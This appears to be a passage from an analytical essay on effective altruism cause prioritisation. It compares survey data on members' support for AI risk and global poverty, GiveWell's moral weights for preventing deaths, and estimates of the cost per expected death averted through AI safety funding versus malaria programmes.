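Respondents rate their own engagement, and in 2019 the description of the highest level mentioned leading a local group or working at an organisation aligned with the movement. The results therefore don't necessarily show that people come round to AI once they have heard all the arguments. One reader of the 2022 results objected that the measure makes people who prioritise global poverty look less committed than they are, because many of them have careers elsewhere and give money. Moss accepted that engagement isn't the same as commitment or impact, but added that people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge also leaned towards longtermist causes. This is a good answer, since the pledge is about giving and doesn't depend on where someone works.

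Researchers also can't draw a random sample of effective altruists, because nobody has a list of them all. The respondents are people who follow the movement's websites and newsletters and choose to answer. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, an analysis of the 2020 survey, traced 465 respondents, nearly 23% of the total, to links from 80,000 Hours. If that site's readers are keener on AI than other members, a prominent link there makes the whole movement look keener than it is. Narrower samples can also give different results. For *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company AE Studio surveyed people who spend more than five hours a week working on one of the movement's causes. A dispute followed about whether effective altruists as a whole are lukewarm about longtermism, and the company's team suspected that its results differed from another survey's largely because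 the two had reached different people.

With that caution, the trend since 2015 is clear enough. Global health and poverty began as the favourite by a wide margin, but AI risk's average rating has risen steadily, and by 2024 the two were about equal. Ratings for most causes peaked in 2020, and since 2022 only those for AI risk and animal welfare have gone up.

Some of this happened because people changed their minds. In 2019, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question told Rethink Charity that they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had started with. Of those who had switched, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards the long-term future. The mix of respondents also changed. The highly engaged made up 44% of the sample in 2019 and 55% in 2022, which by itself would push the average towards AI. But Moss pointed out that support for AI also rose within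 each group, so the changing mix can't fully explain the shift. People who prioritised global poverty may also have left the movement more often than others, which would shift the average without anyone changing their mind. This is harder to check, because people who leave stop answering the surveys.

The latest published results are from the 2024 survey. The answers are nearly two years old, so opinions about AI may have changed since then.

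### Whether ideas explain the choice of cause

In the 2022 survey, people who accepted one of these four ideas tended to accept the others: longtermism, risk neutrality, comfort with long shots, and the importance of digital minds. People who accepted them usually rated AI risk higher, and global poverty and climate change lower. People who believed ants might feel pain were more likely to support animal welfare. The pattern was the same in 2024, and people who prioritised AI were also less willing to defer to mainstream experts.

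Answers to the longtermism question correlated moderately with a preference for longtermist over neartermist causes. Moss put the correlation at 0.457, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.21, so answers to that question account for about a fifth of the variation in people's preferences. He noted that the correlation is high for a single survey question, and that comfort with long shots predicted the preference about as well.

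The four ideas had little relationship with support for biosecurity or nuclear security. This counts against the explanation that members first decide that future people matter, and then choose AI risk as a result. A pandemic or a nuclear war might also end humanity or do it lasting damage, so concern for future people should lead to support for work on those risks too. Perhaps longtermists think that AI is by far the most likely of these to cause extinction. Or perhaps people who have come to expect dramatic things from AI pick up a whole set of ideas along with that expectation. Moss suspects that the two camps differ more in how they judge evidence than in how much they care about the distant future.

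Influence could also run the other way, since someone who takes a job in AI safety will spend her days with colleagues who talk about the long-term future and may come to agree with them. In 2019, Rethink Charity found that, other things equal, members of LessWrong were 20 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future as the top area, and people coached by 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely. People who had joined through The Life You Can Save, a charity that Singer founded, were 16 points more likely to choose global poverty. Those figures don't show that the groups changed anyone's mind, since people choose which groups to join. The models also explained only between 2% and 15% of the variation in people's choices.

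Funding may also affect the results. One reader of the 2022 results wrote that when most movement-building funding supports one area, that area will naturally have many advocates. By that reasoning, it is impressive that global poverty still does so well. Moss agreed that scaling the answers by funding would put poverty ahead almost everywhere, but doubted that influence grows in proportion to money. He also thought that the backing of prominent members mattered separately.

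Some people prioritise AI to protect people alive today, because they expect a catastrophe soon. In the surveys, they can easily look like longtermists. Elsey and Moss counted AI risk as a longtermist cause, while acknowledging that people may support it for other reasons. In 2024 the relevant budget category was labelled "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so these people would probably have put their money there. The surveys don't show how common they are.

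Respondents give mixed accounts of their motives. In the 2023–24 supplement, most said the movement's ideas had drawn them in more than its causes had. But 31.5% thought they would more likely than not have stayed away if the movement hadn't been working on the cause they cared about. That group, at least, may have chosen their cause first.

Law and colleagues also found a gap between principle and action. Effective altruists who scored higher on impartial beneficence expressed stronger support for helping distant strangers as effectively as possible. But they were no more likely to pick the more effective option in a task with 16 choices, such as between saving lives and improving them. One of those choices decided where a real dollar went. They also did not report giving more of their money or time.

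Someone would have to survey the same people year after year to learn whether members' ideas or their causes change first. Rethink Charity noted in 2019 that it had no such data, so it could not tell whether the shifts it saw came from members changing their minds or from different people answering.

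## Decide what preventing a death is worth

GiveWell chooses between malaria programmes, which mostly prevent deaths, and programmes that raise incomes, so it has to compare preventing a death with doubling a poor person's income for a year. It directed $397 million to global health and development in 2024, according to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*. Two donors who both want to do the most good and agree on what each programme achieves can still disagree about where that money should go, because they may value preventing a death differently.

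GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* compares three uses of a $10,000 donation. Very roughly, it could double what 15 very poor people consume for a year, correct clubfoot (a deformity that makes walking difficult) in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. More research could make those figures more accurate, but it wouldn't settle which result is best.

### GiveWell's moral weights

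GiveWell compares outcomes using moral weights, which are numbers for how much one outcome is worth relative to another. GiveWell (2025) assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for one year and measures everything else against that.

| Outcome | Moral weight |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Preventing the loss of one year of healthy life to disability | 2.3 |
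| Preventing a lifetime of clubfoot | 30 |
| Preventing the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Preventing the death of a child aged one to four | 127 |
| Preventing the death of a child aged five to nine | 134 |
| Preventing the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |
| Preventing the death of someone over 80 | 12 |

If a programme saves 100 one-year-olds, it produces 100 × 127 = 12,700 units of value. The value of curing a disability also depends on its severity. Health researchers rate each condition from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death), and GiveWell uses 0.237 for clubfoot in both feet. If treatment spares 100 children 50 years of clubfoot each, it produces 100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 2,725 units.

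Spending $10,000 on cash transfers produces 15 units of value. Spending it on clubfoot treatment produces 8 × 30 = 240, and spending it on malaria prevention produces 2 × 116 = 232, using GiveWell's average of 116 for preventing the death of a child under five from malaria. Clubfoot treatment and malaria prevention are about equal, and cash is far behind. To prefer cash to malaria prevention, a donor would have to value a child's life at less than 7.5 years of doubled consumption.

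That estimate for cash covers only its direct effects. GiveWell now thinks the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people money without conditions, does three to four times as much good as GiveWell had believed. One reason is that recipients spend the money in nearby shops, which helps their neighbours. If we triple the 15 units to reflect this revision, cash is the better choice for anyone who values a child's life at less than about 22 doublings. That threshold is still less than half the weight GiveWell used in early 2019.

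### From staff opinions to surveys

When GiveWell began in 2008, it left such judgements to donors. By 2017 it was combining weights chosen by its staff, and by early 2019 the combined weights were 48 for preventing a child's death and 85 for preventing an adult's. Some staff had considered how a child develops into a person, how much grief a death causes and what people of different ages contribute economically. But they knew little about the lives of the people they were trying to help, and the weights could change whenever staff joined or left.

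GiveWell therefore paid the research organisation IDinsight to ask poor people themselves. Between May and September 2019, IDinsight interviewed about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Ghana and Kenya. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes two main methods.

In one, respondents imagined a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would cut this to 15. On average, they were willing to pay $204 to protect a child under five and $169 to protect someone older. Dividing those amounts by the risk reduction of 5 in 1,000 gives about $41,000 and $34,000 per death prevented. In the other, respondents chose between two programmes for their community, one saving more lives and the other giving more families $1,000. The interviewers kept raising the number of families, and 54% of respondents eventually switched to the cash. Another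 38% chose to save children's lives even when the alternative was $10 million in transfers, and 8% always chose the cash.

IDinsight converted both sets of answers into moral weights.

| Source of the weights | Death under five | Death at five or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, early 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Survey: what people would pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey: choice between programmes | 318 | 167 |
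| GiveWell after the survey | 100 | 100 |
| GiveWell now, for malaria deaths | 116 | 73 |

Respondents valued preventing deaths more highly than GiveWell's staff had, and they gave priority to young children, whereas the staff had favored adults. The preference for children surprised GiveWell, which had thought people might prefer to save the adults who earn money and look after others.

GiveWell had good reasons not to adopt the survey's numbers unchanged. Only about 34% of respondents knew that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than one of 2 in 1,000, fewer than the half expected from guessing. IDinsight based its willingness-to-pay figures on the 62% who showed a basic understanding of the numbers, but this doesn't fix the main problem, which is that the implied value of a life depends heavily on which risk the interviewer mentions. In earlier pilots, making the imaginary vaccine 30 times as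 effective only doubled what people would pay for it. Since the implied value of a life is the payment divided by the risk reduction, it would have fallen to a fifteenth. GiveWell can't use a method this sensitive to determine whether the right weight is 100 or 200.

GiveWell's revised weights of 100 and 100 were a compromise that moved part of the way towards the survey results on both questions. IDinsight credits the respondents with pushing GiveWell to fund more health charities, though GiveWell said the change had no major effect on its recommendations that year.

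The survey also didn't give GiveWell usable weights for particular ages. It didn't cover newborns, and its results implied that seven- and eight-year-olds mattered far more than six- and nine-year-olds, probably because few people answered about each age. In 2020 GiveWell asked roughly 70 of its largest donors whom they would save first. GiveWell (2020) gave the donors' answers 60% of the weight, the views of one fairly typical staff member 10%, and years of life lost 30%, partly as a stand-in for the Ghanaian and Kenyan respondents. GiveWell then scaled the resulting weights so that the values for a malaria death under five and one at five or over averaged 100. A later update, using new data on the ages at which people die of malaria, produced the current values of 116 and 73.

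GiveWell gave the donors' answers the most weight mainly because it found their curve the most plausible. That isn't a strong reason, since it favours whichever source agrees with what GiveWell already believed. GiveWell admits that the donors knew little about the recipients' lives. The African respondents had more influence on how lives compare with income, because the average of 100 comes from the 2019 revision. GiveWell calls its present approach unsatisfactory and a collection of ad hoc adjustments.

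### People who refuse the trade

In January 2025 GiveWell gave IDinsight $299,083 to look for better methods, partly because of the 38% who had never chosen cash. The average weight depended heavily on how researchers treated their answers, and nobody knew whether they meant what they said.

IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes the pilots that followed in Kenya and India. The interviewers asked respondents to explain the questions back to them, gave them time to think, and warned them that people often answer imaginary questions differently from real ones. They also tried rewards designed to encourage honest answers. None of this made people's preferences more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan sample said they would choose saving one more child's life over any number of additional cash transfers. Nearly everyone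 chose a young woman's access to family planning over cash.

A person who would refuse any amount of cash is giving a life infinite weight. Even one such answer makes the average infinite, so in practice the largest sum the interviewer offers determines the result. In 2019 that sum was $10 million.

Some of these respondents were probably stating a sincere moral belief. According to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences*, one common argument in 2019 was that life has inherent value, so no amount of money could justify passing up the chance to save a life. Others may have worried about seeming callous. People in poor countries are often unwilling to pay much for preventive medicine. This suggests they value health less in practice than in interviews, though they may also underestimate how well the medicine works.

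GiveWell replies that infinite weights don't help anyone divide a budget. A government that accepted them would spend nothing on raising incomes as long as it could prevent another death, and no government behaves that way. This is a good reason not to use an infinite weight, but it doesn't show that 100 is high enough. The refusals are some evidence for a higher number, but we can't tell from them how much higher it should be.

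IDinsight concluded that the 2019 willingness-to-pay questions were still the best available for comparing lives with income. In *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, GiveWell had estimated a 5% chance that a review of existing research would change the 116-to-1 ratio by more than half, and a 15% chance that a full follow-up survey would do so, if it funded one. IDinsight has since said it understands that GiveWell is preparing to collect more data.

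GiveWell doesn't seem to have adopted new weights since then. When it updated the description of its cost-effectiveness method in September 2026, it still assigned a value of 1 to a year of doubled consumption and announced no change to the value of preventing a death.

GiveWell has changed how it treats donors who disagree with it. In June 2025 it said it would use a lower bar for income programmes. It could then fund those that look as good as its health grants if you value income gains twice as much as GiveWell does. Suppose GiveWell rates an income programme at 6 times its benchmark and a life-saving programme at 10 times. Doubling the value of income raises both to 12, because the life-saving programme also increases income, as healthier children tend to earn more when they grow up. In GiveWell's 2026 podcast *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, Elie Hassenfeld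 said that questions about how to value these benefits are philosophical and that GiveWell has no special ability to answer them.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, valued health relative to income similarly to GiveWell. Its unit was the good done by giving one dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year, and in 2021 it valued a year of healthy life at 100,000 units. If an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, a year of healthy life is worth about 2.9 years of doubled income, compared with GiveWell's 2.3. In December 2025, the funder wanted its global health grants to do roughly 2,000 units of good per dollar. If it still uses the 2021 value, it would pay up to about $50 for a year of healthy life.

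### Three accounts of why death is bad

GiveWell built its age curve from people's opinions, not from a theory of why death is bad. Plant, McGuire and Dupret wrote *The elephant in the bednet* (2022) for the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on how people feel about their lives. The paper examines what happens if a donor does start with a theory of why death is bad, and it considers three.

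Deprivationism holds that death is bad because it takes away the good life a person would otherwise have had. On this view, the younger the victim, the more she loses, so a newborn's death is the worst. Many people disagree, and donors and staff at GiveWell tended to think it worse for an older child to die than a newborn.

The time-relative interest account explains why they might be right. On this view, a death is worse the more good life the victim loses and the more strongly her mind connects her to that future, through memories, plans and desires. A newborn has almost no such connection, so her death is less bad for her than a five-year-old's, even though she loses more years. GiveWell's curve, which peaks between ages five and nine, most resembles this account. One difficulty is that a newborn is just as weakly connected to herself at thirty, yet most people think that preventing an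 illness she would have at that age matters fully.

Epicureans argue that death isn't bad for the person who dies, because someone has to exist to be harmed and the dead don't exist. On this view, pain before a death and grief after it still count. Few people can accept that a child's painless death is no misfortune for the child, but some come close in the case of infants. A reader of GiveWell's blog guessed that most of the moral weight of a young child's death comes from the parents' suffering. A staff member replied that GiveWell doesn't model grief separately, although some people interviewed in 2019 had mentioned it.

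Plant and colleagues also ask how good a life must be before it is worth extending. Researchers often ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. The neutral point is the score at which life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. For a deprivationist, the value of saving someone is the gap between her satisfaction and the neutral point, multiplied by the years she gains.

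A WELLBY is a rise of one point in life satisfaction for one year. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) proposed using it to set GiveWell's weights. If a child would live 60 more years at a satisfaction of 5, saving her is worth 5 × 60 = 300 WELLBYs with the neutral point at 0, 180 with it at 2, and nothing with it at 5. The neutral point doesn't affect the value of cash or therapy, because raising someone from 4 to 5 is a gain of one point wherever the neutral point lies.

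Plant and colleagues applied these ideas to GiveDirectly, to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, and to StrongMinds, which provides group therapy for depression. The table shows the approximate results, with the neutral point at 0.

| Charity | Account of death | WELLBYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| StrongMinds | Any | 77 |
| GiveDirectly | Any | 9 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | Deprivationism | 90 |
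| Against Malaria Foundation | Time-relative interest, two versions | 56 or 41 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | Epicureanism | 6 |

By their calculation, the Against Malaria Foundation ranges from 1.3 times better than StrongMinds to 12 times worse, though the rounded figures here make its lead in the best case slightly smaller. It comes out ahead only if the donor accepts deprivationism and puts the neutral point below 1. Under the other accounts, its score falls further as the neutral point rises, except under Epicureanism, where it stays at about 6.

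The Happier Lives Institute has since revised many of the underlying estimates, including those for StrongMinds, so these figures are too outdated to use for choosing a charity today. GiveWell also disputed them, estimating in 2023 that StrongMinds produced 17 WELLBYs per $1,000 and bed nets produced 70. If we replace 77 with 17 in the table, bed nets do better under every account except Epicureanism. The choice of theory could reverse the ranking so easily only because Plant and colleagues had estimated that the two charities were fairly close. With GiveWell's numbers, a donor would need a much more unusual view of death, or a high neutral point, to prefer therapy.

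### Deaths in a catastrophe

Bed nets mainly save young children, while human extinction would kill people of every age, so the three accounts affect the two causes differently. The earlier break-even point of 1 in 40 million counted the deaths of everyone now alive equally. If a $1 million AI grant reduced the chance of extinction by that much, it would prevent as many expected deaths among people now alive as a malaria grant that prevents 200.

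Suppose the 200 are all under five and would each live 60 more years, while the average person alive has 40 years left. Suppose too that everyone's life is equally good, and that a death under five counts for half as much under the time-relative interest account as under deprivationism. GiveWell's present weights average roughly 90 across the world's population, if we fill in the ages between the published ones. Each row of the table uses its own units, so only the last column can be compared between rows.

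| How to value a death | 200 malaria deaths | Extinction | Reduction in risk at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every death equal | 200 | 8 billion | 1 in 40 million |
| Deprivationism | 12,000 | 320 billion | 1 in 27 million |
| Time-relative interest | 6,000 | 300 billion | 1 in 50 million |
| GiveWell staff, early 2019 | 9,600 | 660 billion | 1 in 68 million |
| Survey choice between programmes, 2019 | 63,600 | 1.4 trillion | 1 in 23 million |
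| GiveWell now | 23,200 | 720 billion | 1 in 31 million |
| Epicureanism | 0 | 0 | None |

Deprivationism strengthens the case for malaria grants, because a child loses more years than the average victim of extinction. An AI grant then has to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 27 million to do as much good. The time-relative interest account weakens the case for malaria grants, because it discounts the deaths of the very young, who make up all the malaria victims but under a tenth of humanity. GiveWell's changes since early 2019 have made malaria grants look about twice as good relative to AI safety, without any new evidence about either.

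Except under Epicureanism, though, the point at which the two causes tie moves only by a factor of about three. Bed nets and AI safety both prevent deaths, so changing the value of preventing every death by the same proportion doesn't change their ranking. Only the relative value of saving children and adults can do that. A donor choosing between these two causes therefore doesn't need to know whether a life is worth 50 or 200 years of doubled income.

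She needs to know what preventing a death is worth if she is also considering cash transfers. An AI grant that lowers the risk by 1 in a billion prevents 8 expected deaths, worth about 720 units at GiveWell's present weights. Spending the $1 million on cash transfers doubles consumption for about 1,500 people for a year, which is worth about 1,500 units, roughly twice as much. With the weights from the survey's choice between programmes, the AI grant is worth about 1,430 units, nearly as much as cash. If cash does three times as much good as this estimate, as GiveWell now thinks, it does far more good than the AI grant with either set of weights.

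If we don't assume that everyone's life is equally good, the neutral point can matter more than age. Suppose a child saved from malaria would have an average life satisfaction of 4.5, and the average person alive has 5.5. With the neutral point at 0, a year of the average person's life is worth about 1.2 times a year of the child's. With the neutral point at 4, it is worth three times as much. Preventing extinction then looks better than preventing malaria partly because the children are poor. This doesn't violate MacAskill's impartiality condition, which requires equal concern for equal wellbeing, but many people who joined the movement to help the poor would reject this reasoning. GiveWell's published weights avoid the problem because they vary with age but not with life satisfaction.

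Epicureanism has the most extreme effect. Under it, bed nets keep a little of their value, about 6 WELLBYs per $1,000 in Plant and colleagues' estimate. A sudden extinction would leave nobody to grieve, so preventing it would spare people now alive some fear and pain but do almost nothing else for them. An Epicurean who cared only about people now alive would fund therapy first and bed nets well ahead of AI safety. She could still put AI safety first if she thought it mattered that future generations exist, because Epicurus's argument is about people who die, not people who are never born.

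## Compare the cost of preventing deaths among people now alive

A donor who counts only people now alive needs to know what it costs to save a life through GiveWell's charities, and what it costs to prevent one expected death from AI. GiveWell publishes the cost for its charities. For AI, she can use this formula:

cost per expected death averted = spending ÷ (people at risk × reduction in probability)

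The reduction in risk has to be absolute, measured in percentage points. Cutting a 10% risk by one hundredth of itself leaves 9.9%, while cutting it by one percentage point leaves 9%, a reduction ten times as large. People who write that a programme "reduces the risk by 1%" often don't say which they mean.

### Lifland's estimate from 2022

In 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland used this formula to test whether AI risk would still come first for someone who gave future people no weight. Several years earlier, 80,000 Hours had estimated that an extra $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. Lifland assumed 30 years of spending, or $3 billion in total. He couldn't tell whether the 1% was relative or absolute, so he treated it as relative, which he thought was more reasonable. He used Toby Ord's figure of 10% for the risk itself.

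On those assumptions, spending $3 billion on AI safety lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people at risk, that prevents 8 million expected deaths, at $375 each. GiveWell put the cost of saving a life at $4,500 at the time, so AI safety looked 12 times cheaper.

At $4,500 per life, the same $3 billion would save about 667,000 people, or 0.008% of the world's 8 billion. The AI spending therefore only had to lower the risk by about 0.008 percentage points to break even. Lifland's guess about what the money achieves could have been 12 times too high without changing the ranking.

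His estimate implies that a $1 million AI grant lowers the risk by 1 in 3 million and prevents about 2,700 expected deaths, while the same amount spent on malaria prevents 200. Earlier sections used a reduction of 1 in a billion for illustration, which is more than 300 times smaller and implies a cost of $125,000 per death. The AI grant would prevent as many expected deaths as the malaria spending if it lowered the risk by 1 in 40 million, which is between these two figures.

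Lifland called the options "approximately" as cost-effective as each other, meaning within a factor of 10 to 100, so he didn't conclude that AI safety was the better one. He allowed such a wide range because his inputs were rough, as his figures for other risks show. One paper had estimated that cutting biological risk by a hundredth would cost $250 billion, which comes to about $104,000 per death prevented if the risk is 3%. The paper called its estimate conservative, so Lifland used $1,000 instead. He said he was assuming the same tractability for nuclear war, but he put $25 billion into the formula and got $1,250. With $250 billion in both calculations, preventing a death costs $12,500 for nuclear war and $104,000 for biological risk. If both get the hundredfold discount he gave biological risk, the figures are about $125 and $1,000. Either way, preventing a death from nuclear war is about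 eight times cheaper, whereas in his table it was slightly more expensive.

His table also listed "general" work on existential risk at $125 to $1,250 per life. That range came from a proposed fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage point of risk removed. As one reader pointed out, a funder's willingness to pay that much isn't evidence that anyone can reduce the risk for that amount.

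### What it costs to save a child's life now

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives average costs for the grants it directed between 2022 and 2024.

| Programme | Cost per life saved | Lives saved by $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 286 |
| Preventive malaria medicine | $4,000 | 250 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination | $4,500 | 222 |
| Bed nets | $5,500 | 182 |

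The round figure of 200 deaths prevented for $1 million, or $5,000 each, falls inside this range. At $5,000 each, the $3 billion in Lifland's example would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.0075 percentage points to match the charities, which is very close to his original break-even point because the cost of saving a life has hardly changed.

GiveWell (2024) worked through an example from Nigeria. A monthly course of malaria medicine costs about $1.37 to deliver, so $3,000 pays for 2,189 courses, enough to protect 498 young children through a rainy season. Without the medicine, GiveWell would expect 4.1 malaria deaths a year among those children and the older ones around them, 2.9 of them during the season. Studies suggest the medicine prevents 46% of the deaths during the season, or 1.3. GiveWell then lowers this to 1.0 because it expects its donation to lead other funders to move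 some of their money elsewhere. Lifland's estimate includes no such deduction, although a gift to an AI safety group might also lead another donor to give less.

An extra donation may save fewer lives per dollar than the average grant. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered programmes that did at least 8 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, and its grants averaged about 16 times. If new money goes to programmes near the threshold, it does about half as much good as the average grant, and the equivalent of saving one life could cost nearer $10,000.

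GiveWell's totals give a loose check on the average. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, it directed $427 million that year and expects to save about 86,000 lives, or one for about every $5,000. The money includes funding for programmes with other goals, which the count of lives leaves out, so the programmes that aim to save lives should cost less than this per life saved.

GiveWell's estimates also have weaknesses. GiveWell (2026) plans to investigate why malaria hasn't declined despite more than $1 billion of its funding. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* raises doubt about the assumption in its models that each year's nets, medicine or vitamins save different children. If the same frail children are at risk every year, GiveWell is counting some of them more than once. Either problem could substantially raise the cost per life saved, but GiveWell's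 main estimates are backed by trials, which don't exist for extinction prevention.

### How likely researchers think an AI catastrophe is

Lifland's 10% was one philosopher's judgement, but a recent survey of AI researchers produced the same number. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, covers the survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI venues and analysed answers from 1,580 people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%.

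*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to the same question was only 5% a year earlier. The mean was 16.2% then and barely changed over the year. Respondents also disagree widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in December 2024 a quarter of researchers put the chance at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more.

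People who work on AI safety often give higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton recently called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

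The table keeps Lifland's assumption that $3 billion removes a hundredth of the risk, and changes only the risk.

| Risk of extinction | Who gives it | Cost per expected death averted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Lower quartile of researchers, 2024 | $3,750 |
| 5% | Median researcher, 2023 | $750 |
| 10% | Median researcher, 2024 | $375 |
| 25% | Upper quartile of researchers, 2024 | $150 |
| 50% | Irving | $75 |

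Even if the risk from AI is 1%, AI safety work costs about as much per death prevented as GiveWell's cheapest programmes. So a donor who accepts the assumption about tractability doesn't have to settle whether the risk is 5% or 25%.

One reason not to put the survey numbers directly into the formula is that the researchers were asked about extinction or disempowerment, and people could lose control of their future without dying. If half the probability is for outcomes in which nobody is killed, every cost per death prevented in the table doubles.

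The other reason is that the forecasts for mass death are lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a panel of experts made in May and June 2026 of the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median forecast is 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. But a catastrophe that just passes the panel's threshold would kill 800 million people, not 8 billion. If $3 billion removed a hundredth of that risk, the cost per death prevented would be $3,750 in the rapid scenario and $18,750 in the slow one. The cost would be lower if some of these catastrophes killed far more people, but the panel didn't forecast extinction separately.

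### Whether the money lowers the risk

The claim that $3 billion removes a hundredth of the risk is close to a guess. No trial or historical record supports it, and the $375 figure depends on it. If $3 billion removes only a thousandth of the risk, the cost is $3,750.

How much a donation can reduce the risk also depends on the size of the risk. Someone might put the risk at 90% because she thinks the technical problem is nearly hopeless, and more research may then achieve very little. Someone else might put it at 1% because she expects companies to fix the problem anyway for commercial reasons, which also leaves little for a donor to do. In either case, the donor needs a reason to think that the outcome is still open and that this work could change it.

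Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied to Lifland that the bigger problem was diminishing returns. He expected the first $1 billion spent on existential risk to be very cost-effective, but thought the world would probably spend at least tens of billions over the next few decades, and perhaps hundreds. A new donation would add to that spending, at a point where he guessed returns were 10 to 100 times lower. Multiplying $375 by 10 to 100 gives $3,750 to $37,500 per death prevented. At the lower end, AI safety is still slightly cheaper than malaria prevention, and at the upper end it is more than seven times as expensive. Todd concluded that someone who cared only about the present could easily prefer bed nets.

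He had made a more optimistic calculation in a 2021 newsletter. At $3,000 per life, GiveWell's charities could save a hundredth of the world's population for about $234 billion, if they could keep saving lives at that price. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore save present lives more cheaply if it cost less than that. He thought $234 billion would be enough to achieve this reduction, since the world was spending under $300 million a year on the most important work. But the first percentage point might cost $10 billion and the next over $100 billion, so the advantage over GiveWell's charities could shrink from more than twentyfold to about twofold or less.

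Lifland found diminishing returns plausible but not obvious. In a mature field, people solve the easy problems first, but he thought AI safety was too unformed to have many easy problems. Others in the discussion suggested logarithmic returns, in which each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. The cost of the next improvement then rises in proportion to total spending. If preventing a death costs $375 when the field has spent $3 billion, it costs $5,000 when the field has spent $40 billion, and malaria prevention is cheaper from then on.

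A donor today is further along that curve than one in 2022, because AI companies and governments now pay for a lot of safety work. It is hard to say how much further, because a company that trains its model to follow instructions is doing safety research and improving its product at the same time, and its accounts won't separate the two.

That overlap also means that safety work could do harm, because making AI systems more useful may speed up the development of dangerous ones. Lifland was unsure whether past efforts, apart from recruiting people into the field, had made things better. Suppose a grant has a 40% chance of lowering the risk by the expected amount, a 40% chance of doing nothing, and a 20% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it achieves a fifth of what Lifland assumed, and the cost per death prevented rises from $375 to $1,875. If the grant is as likely to raise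 the risk as to lower it, the expected benefit is zero, so no amount of money would prevent deaths on average.

I would put more weight on these doubts than on any disagreement about the probability of extinction.

Using either quartile of the researchers' estimates instead of the median changes the cost by a factor of 10 at most. Todd's discount alone could change it by a factor of 100, and the chance of harm could eliminate the benefit.

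### Who would still be alive

Another reader noticed that Lifland had counted all 8 billion people now alive as potential victims of a catastrophe at any time this century. If it happens late in the century, many of them will already have died of something else, and the survivors will be old and have fewer years to lose. People not yet born, whom this donor doesn't count, will have taken their place.

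To estimate the size of the correction, suppose everyone lives to 80 and the world has equal numbers of people at every age, so that the average person has 40 years left. After *t* years, the share of today's people still alive is 1 − *t*/80. A catastrophe at that point could take (1 − *t*/80)² of the years that today's people now have left.

| Years until the catastrophe | Today's people still alive | Their remaining years still to lose | $375 per death becomes |
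|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 88% | $400 |
| 18 | 78% | 60% | $480 |
| 45 | 44% | 19% | $860 |
| 75 | 6% | Under 1% | $6,000 |

The middle rows match a change in what AI researchers expect. Portfolio reports that in 2016 they saw a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, 45 years away. In the December 2024 survey, that date was 2042, 18 years away. If a catastrophe came at about the forecast date, the shorter timeline would cut the cost per death prevented by almost half.

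The Forecasting Research Institute panel expects the danger to last longer than that. In its rapid scenario, the median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so half the century's risk comes after 2050. If the simple model spreads the risk over those periods, about 62% of today's people would be alive when the catastrophe came, and the cost of preventing one death among them rises from $375 to about $600.

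Short timelines also limit what a donor can achieve. Lifland's $3 billion is spread over 30 years. If the catastrophe comes in five, only $500 million will have been spent, and research that takes a decade to produce results will come too late.

The ages of the people saved affect the comparison even if the catastrophe is close. GiveWell gives a weight of 86 to preventing a death at age forty and 127 to preventing the death of a child aged one to four. If the average victim of extinction is forty and nets save children aged one to four, a cost of $375 per death prevented by averting extinction is equivalent to 375 × 127 ÷ 86, or roughly $550, per child saved by nets.

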